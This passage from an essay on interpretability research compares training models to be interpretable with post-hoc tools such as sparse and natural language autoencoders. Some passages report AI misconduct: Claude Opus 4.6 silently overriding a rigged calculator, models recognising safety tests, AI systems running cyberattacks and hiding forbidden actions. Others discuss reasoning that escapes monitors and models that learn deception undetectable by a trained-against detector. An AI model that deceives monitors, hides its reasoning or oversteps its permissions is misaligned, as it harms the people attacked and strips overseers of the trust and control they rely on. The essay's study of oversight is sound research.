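| Steerling-like model | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | Weakest, with a different method of changing concepts |
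| Bottleneck with isolated, consistent residual | Lowest of the four interpretable models | About two thirds |

The last design is a better way to build a residual, with the best perplexity of the interpretable models and more control over the output than the unrestricted design. But the paper's abstract states that such models match ordinary ones "without making any compromise on interpretability", while the results section reports that residuals close only most of the perplexity gap.

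The larger problem is that most of the model's accuracy in this experiment came through the residual, which nobody can interpret. With the residual switched off, the new design's perplexity was about as bad as that of the bottleneck without one. A tenfold difference in perplexity is a difference of 2.3 in loss, whereas SoLU models differ from ordinary ones by hundredths. Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design, but in this design the trade-off remains, between the interpretable part of the model and the residual. A developer therefore has to ask how much of each prediction the residual supplies.

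Consistency does not remove this difficulty, because it preserves changes in scores but not in decisions. If the residual raises the score for "raven" enough, the model can still predict "raven" after a correction that raises the score for "crow".

Madsen and colleagues faced the same choice at a larger scale with Steerling-8B. They kept its residual because leaving it out reduced capability too much. The model's predictions also became worse when Barbiero and colleagues left it only its 16 most active named concepts for each prediction, few enough for a person to read. They do not recommend using the model that way.

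## Why most interpretability research still works on finished models

Only eight of the 59 methods listed in Zhang and colleagues' survey were active. Among methods that explain a network with rules, 18 were passive and two were active. Only the methods that explain a prediction by showing examples were evenly split, with two of each.

Researchers have since developed many other active methods, including most of the six cases above, but passive methods still dominate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes three starting points for most current tools: features learned by sparse autoencoders and similar methods, directions in a model's internal space, and separate models that describe activations in words. Researchers apply all three after a model has been trained.

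### Convenience, cost and who benefits

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues attribute the popularity of passive methods to convenience. Researchers can apply them to most existing networks with little adjustment, and some methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. An active method works only with a compatible network and often needs special data. ProtoPNet, for example, needs a network that divides a picture into patches, and Guide Labs had to label 1.5 trillion tokens with concepts before it could train Steerling. But Zhang and colleagues also note that passive methods offer no easy way to build in what experts already know about a task.

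Training a network to be interpretable also produces a different network from the one people are using. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer needs to know what went wrong in that chatbot, and the new network might not have the same fault.

Few groups can afford to train large models. Training Steerling took hundreds of graphics processors for weeks, and Drori's replication of OpenAI's weight-sparse work used much smaller models. Researchers can test a post-hoc tool on a capable model they download, but to test an active method they have to train a network for each setting of the penalty, plus an ordinary network for comparison. This is probably why nobody has measured how much Steerling's concepts reduce accuracy at full size, since that would mean training a second model with 8 billion parameters.

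Developers who can afford to train interpretable models may have little reason to do so. Suppose training a model costs $100 million and making it interpretable takes 20 percent more compute. The developer pays the extra $20 million, but much of the benefit goes to users, regulators and outside researchers. A competitor who skips this can spend the $20 million on a more capable model.

These figures are invented, and no one measured how much such incentives matter in any of the six cases. But developers adopted mixture-of-experts models to save computing power, and any gain in interpretability was a side effect. Cetin and colleagues likewise made activations sparse to speed models up. An active method that also saves money avoids the problem, as does one from a company like Guide Labs, which builds its models around interpretability.

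### What post-hoc tools can now do

Passive methods have also become more useful. A sparse autoencoder learns from a model's recorded activations without changing the model. Anthropic was still developing the technique in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* presented a "turn-averaged" version.

The explanations are incomplete, however. Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to convert lost performance into compute accurately.

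Bushnaq's estimate is close to the compute penalty of weight-sparse models, but the two losses have different consequences. Users of a weight-sparse model get a less capable model for their money. Inserting a sparse autoencoder also lowers a model's performance, but users can keep using the original model, so the drop only shows how much the explanation leaves out.

Sparse autoencoders also produce features that someone still has to interpret. Anthropic writes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves". Its newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models:

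1. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives the list of numbers h that one layer produced for one token, and writes a short description.
2. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the same model's earlier layers. It sees only the description and tries to reproduce h.

Training rewards both for making the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

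1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from h̄, and the reconstructions at an average squared distance of 3 from the correct values, the result is 0.7. After initial practice on summaries of text, the tools scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Fully trained ones scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The description is a bottleneck made of words, but it is part of the tool, not the model. It may share a weakness with concept bottlenecks, since the verbaliser could learn to encode information in odd details of wording that mean nothing to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning.

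### Finding faults in Claude

Anthropic used the tool to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. In five such conversations, the language of the eventual answer appeared in the tool's descriptions long before the model began to write in it, sometimes before any clue in the question that might explain the choice. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

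In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An analysis based on sparse autoencoder features supported this, showing that the early answer influenced the final one more than the calculator's result did.

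The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and that statements repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these statements against the text, but they have no similar way to check statements about what a model has inferred but not written down.

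Models sometimes recognise that a conversation is a safety test, which makes the test a poor guide to their normal behaviour. Researchers tested indirectly whether the method's descriptions could reveal this recognition. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and both were about designing tests.

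A natural language autoencoder describes what an activation contains, not how the model computed it, so it cannot replace a circuit. It also requires training two more large models. But it has helped trace a fault in a commercial model to that model's training data, and none of the active methods described above has a comparable record on a widely used model.

### Shorter deadlines

Developers increasingly want this kind of help. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had changed direction over the past year. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written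 reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason Lindsey gives is that developers need to explain incidents in which AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real people and computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

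Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could solve directly and measure.

Active methods do not fit these priorities well. An investigation of an incident has to examine the model that caused it. Before a new architecture could help with a leading model, it would need small experiments, a scaling study and a full training run, and these would be hard to complete in 18 months. But the team's concern about hidden reasoning also supports active methods in the longer term. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a model designed so that people can follow its internal steps becomes more valuable.

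### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Active methods may also be solving a problem that ordinary networks do not have. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that attracted wide attention in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence while at OpenAI.

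Much of this research came from studying InceptionV1, an early image classifier with a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that others had introduced to help deep layers learn. Its size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, rather than the mix of unrelated things that superposition would predict. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had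 separate neurons for different kinds of car.

Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually takes on related patterns. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

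Cammarata also studies the language model Qwen3-32B, treating a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model, but the two results are not directly comparable because both the models and the tools have changed. He warns that his estimates are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job.

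Two later studies give partial support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

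Critics doubt that these results amount to an understanding of large models. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Even so, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

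In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), forum writer testingthewaters questions the evidence because of the data it is based on. Researchers study a model's internal workings partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts they use to test their descriptions of neurons. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text might do something else on unusual text.

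The same post reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by 2.9 percent. This small increase may matter, because on the Steerling developers' scaling curve for ordinary left-to-right models, it corresponds to having about 1.6 times less compute. The conversion is rough because the models are different, but it suggests that weak activations are collectively useful.

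If Cammarata is right, methods that try to give every concept its own neuron, such as SoLU, are less necessary than their designers thought. Methods that simplify connections would still be useful, because readable neurons can be linked by millions of connections, and Turner and colleagues found harmful ones when they measured connections directly. The InceptionV1 result is also encouraging for anyone who hopes to design interpretable networks, because it shows that changing the architecture can make a large difference to interpretability, and in this case developers wanted the changes anyway.

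### Optimising an imperfect measure

People disagree about Cammarata's percentages partly because there is no agreed measure of interpretability. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to evaluate explanations, taken from earlier work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Researchers can test whether explanations help people with a real task, ask people to judge the explanations, or calculate a substitute measure such as the size of a decision tree. Only the substitute measure is practical to calculate repeatedly throughout training, so active methods optimise that.

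A simple calculation shows the risk. Suppose a network's measured interpretability is its true interpretability plus an error, and that the two vary independently across networks, each following a bell curve. If a developer picks a network that scores m points above average, its true interpretability is, on average,

m · σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

points above average. Here σ_T is the spread of true interpretability and σ_E is the spread of the error. If the spreads are equal, a network that scores 10 points above average is really only 5 points better. If the error varies three times as much as true interpretability, it is only 1 point better.

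Training can make this worse than choosing among existing networks does, because it changes the weights in whatever direction improves the score, including directions that increase only the error.

In all six cases, a network could satisfy the chosen measure or design rule without becoming understandable. A short decision tree can make different predictions from the network it is meant to explain, and ProtoPNet can match patches that look different to a person. Concept variables can encode information that their names don't describe. A SoLU model can keep features in small activations that normalisation scales back up, and a small circuit in a weight-sparse model may work differently from the complete model. Steerling can attribute most of a prediction to concepts but little of it to named ones.

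Passive methods also rely on imperfect measures, but their mistakes are easier to correct. If a sparse autoencoder gives a misleading explanation, another researcher can study the same network with a better tool. Training a network to satisfy a misleading measure, however, changes the network, so correcting the mistake may mean retraining it.

The lack of a common measure also makes active methods hard to justify. A developer can see that a method lowers accuracy by two points, but has no standard way to judge whether shorter trees or smaller circuits are worth that loss.

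### Should developers train against an interpretability tool?

Some researchers consider it dangerous to use an interpretability tool to examine a model's activations during training and let the results affect the model's reward. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two warnings against this approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the approach "the Most Forbidden Technique".

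If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception in its activations, training will reduce the number of alarms. The model may become more honest, or it may become deceptive in a form that the detector misses. The penalty rewards both outcomes equally, so the absence of alarms is no longer good evidence of honesty. Mowshowitz therefore recommends training only on a model's final output and reserving interpretability tools for checking how the model reached it.

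Byrnes agrees that applying this approach straightforwardly to language models is almost certainly a bad idea, unless interpretability tools become so good that nothing can escape them. He defends a different design, based on the human brain. People can feel distress when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, even though they can't see it. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs, and so already does something like interpretability-based training.

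In his simplified account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately:

value of a plan = w · b

The list b represents beliefs about the plan, and the weights w represent desires. Beliefs change when predictions are wrong, and desires change in response to reward. An interpretability tool could read b and adjust the reward. The adjusted reward would change only w, so it would put no direct pressure on the representations the tool reads. In an ordinary language model, the same weights hold both kinds of information, so a penalty can change the representations the tool depends on.

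Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026, saying that if a bad plan that the tool misses already exists by chance, reward can still make the system choose it more often. He considers the design worth studying but does not claim it would work.

A comment on the post suggests applying rewards from an interpretability tool only to the parts of a language model that correspond to desires. Such parts may not exist, and the commenter asks whether developers would have to create them during the first stage of training, and whether the model would then perform as well as others. Creating them would itself be an active method. Researchers continued to argue about the general warning through 2026, and one post from July is titled *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*.

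Unlike training against a detector, building structure into an architecture does not specifically reward a model for hiding signs of deception. A weight-sparse transformer has few connections whatever it is computing, and its training does not penalise those signs. The task loss may still favour passing information in ways that bypass a constraint, as concept leakage shows, because that information improves predictions.

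Interpretability penalties are closer to the case that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz describe, because they reward a network for scoring well on a measure. The risk depends on what the measure rewards. Steerling's concept loss rewards the model for recognising that a text is about deception, which trains the model to make that concept easy to read. If Steerling's developers instead penalised the model whenever its own answers activated a "deception" concept, they would be training against a detector, and the concept would become a less reliable warning sign.
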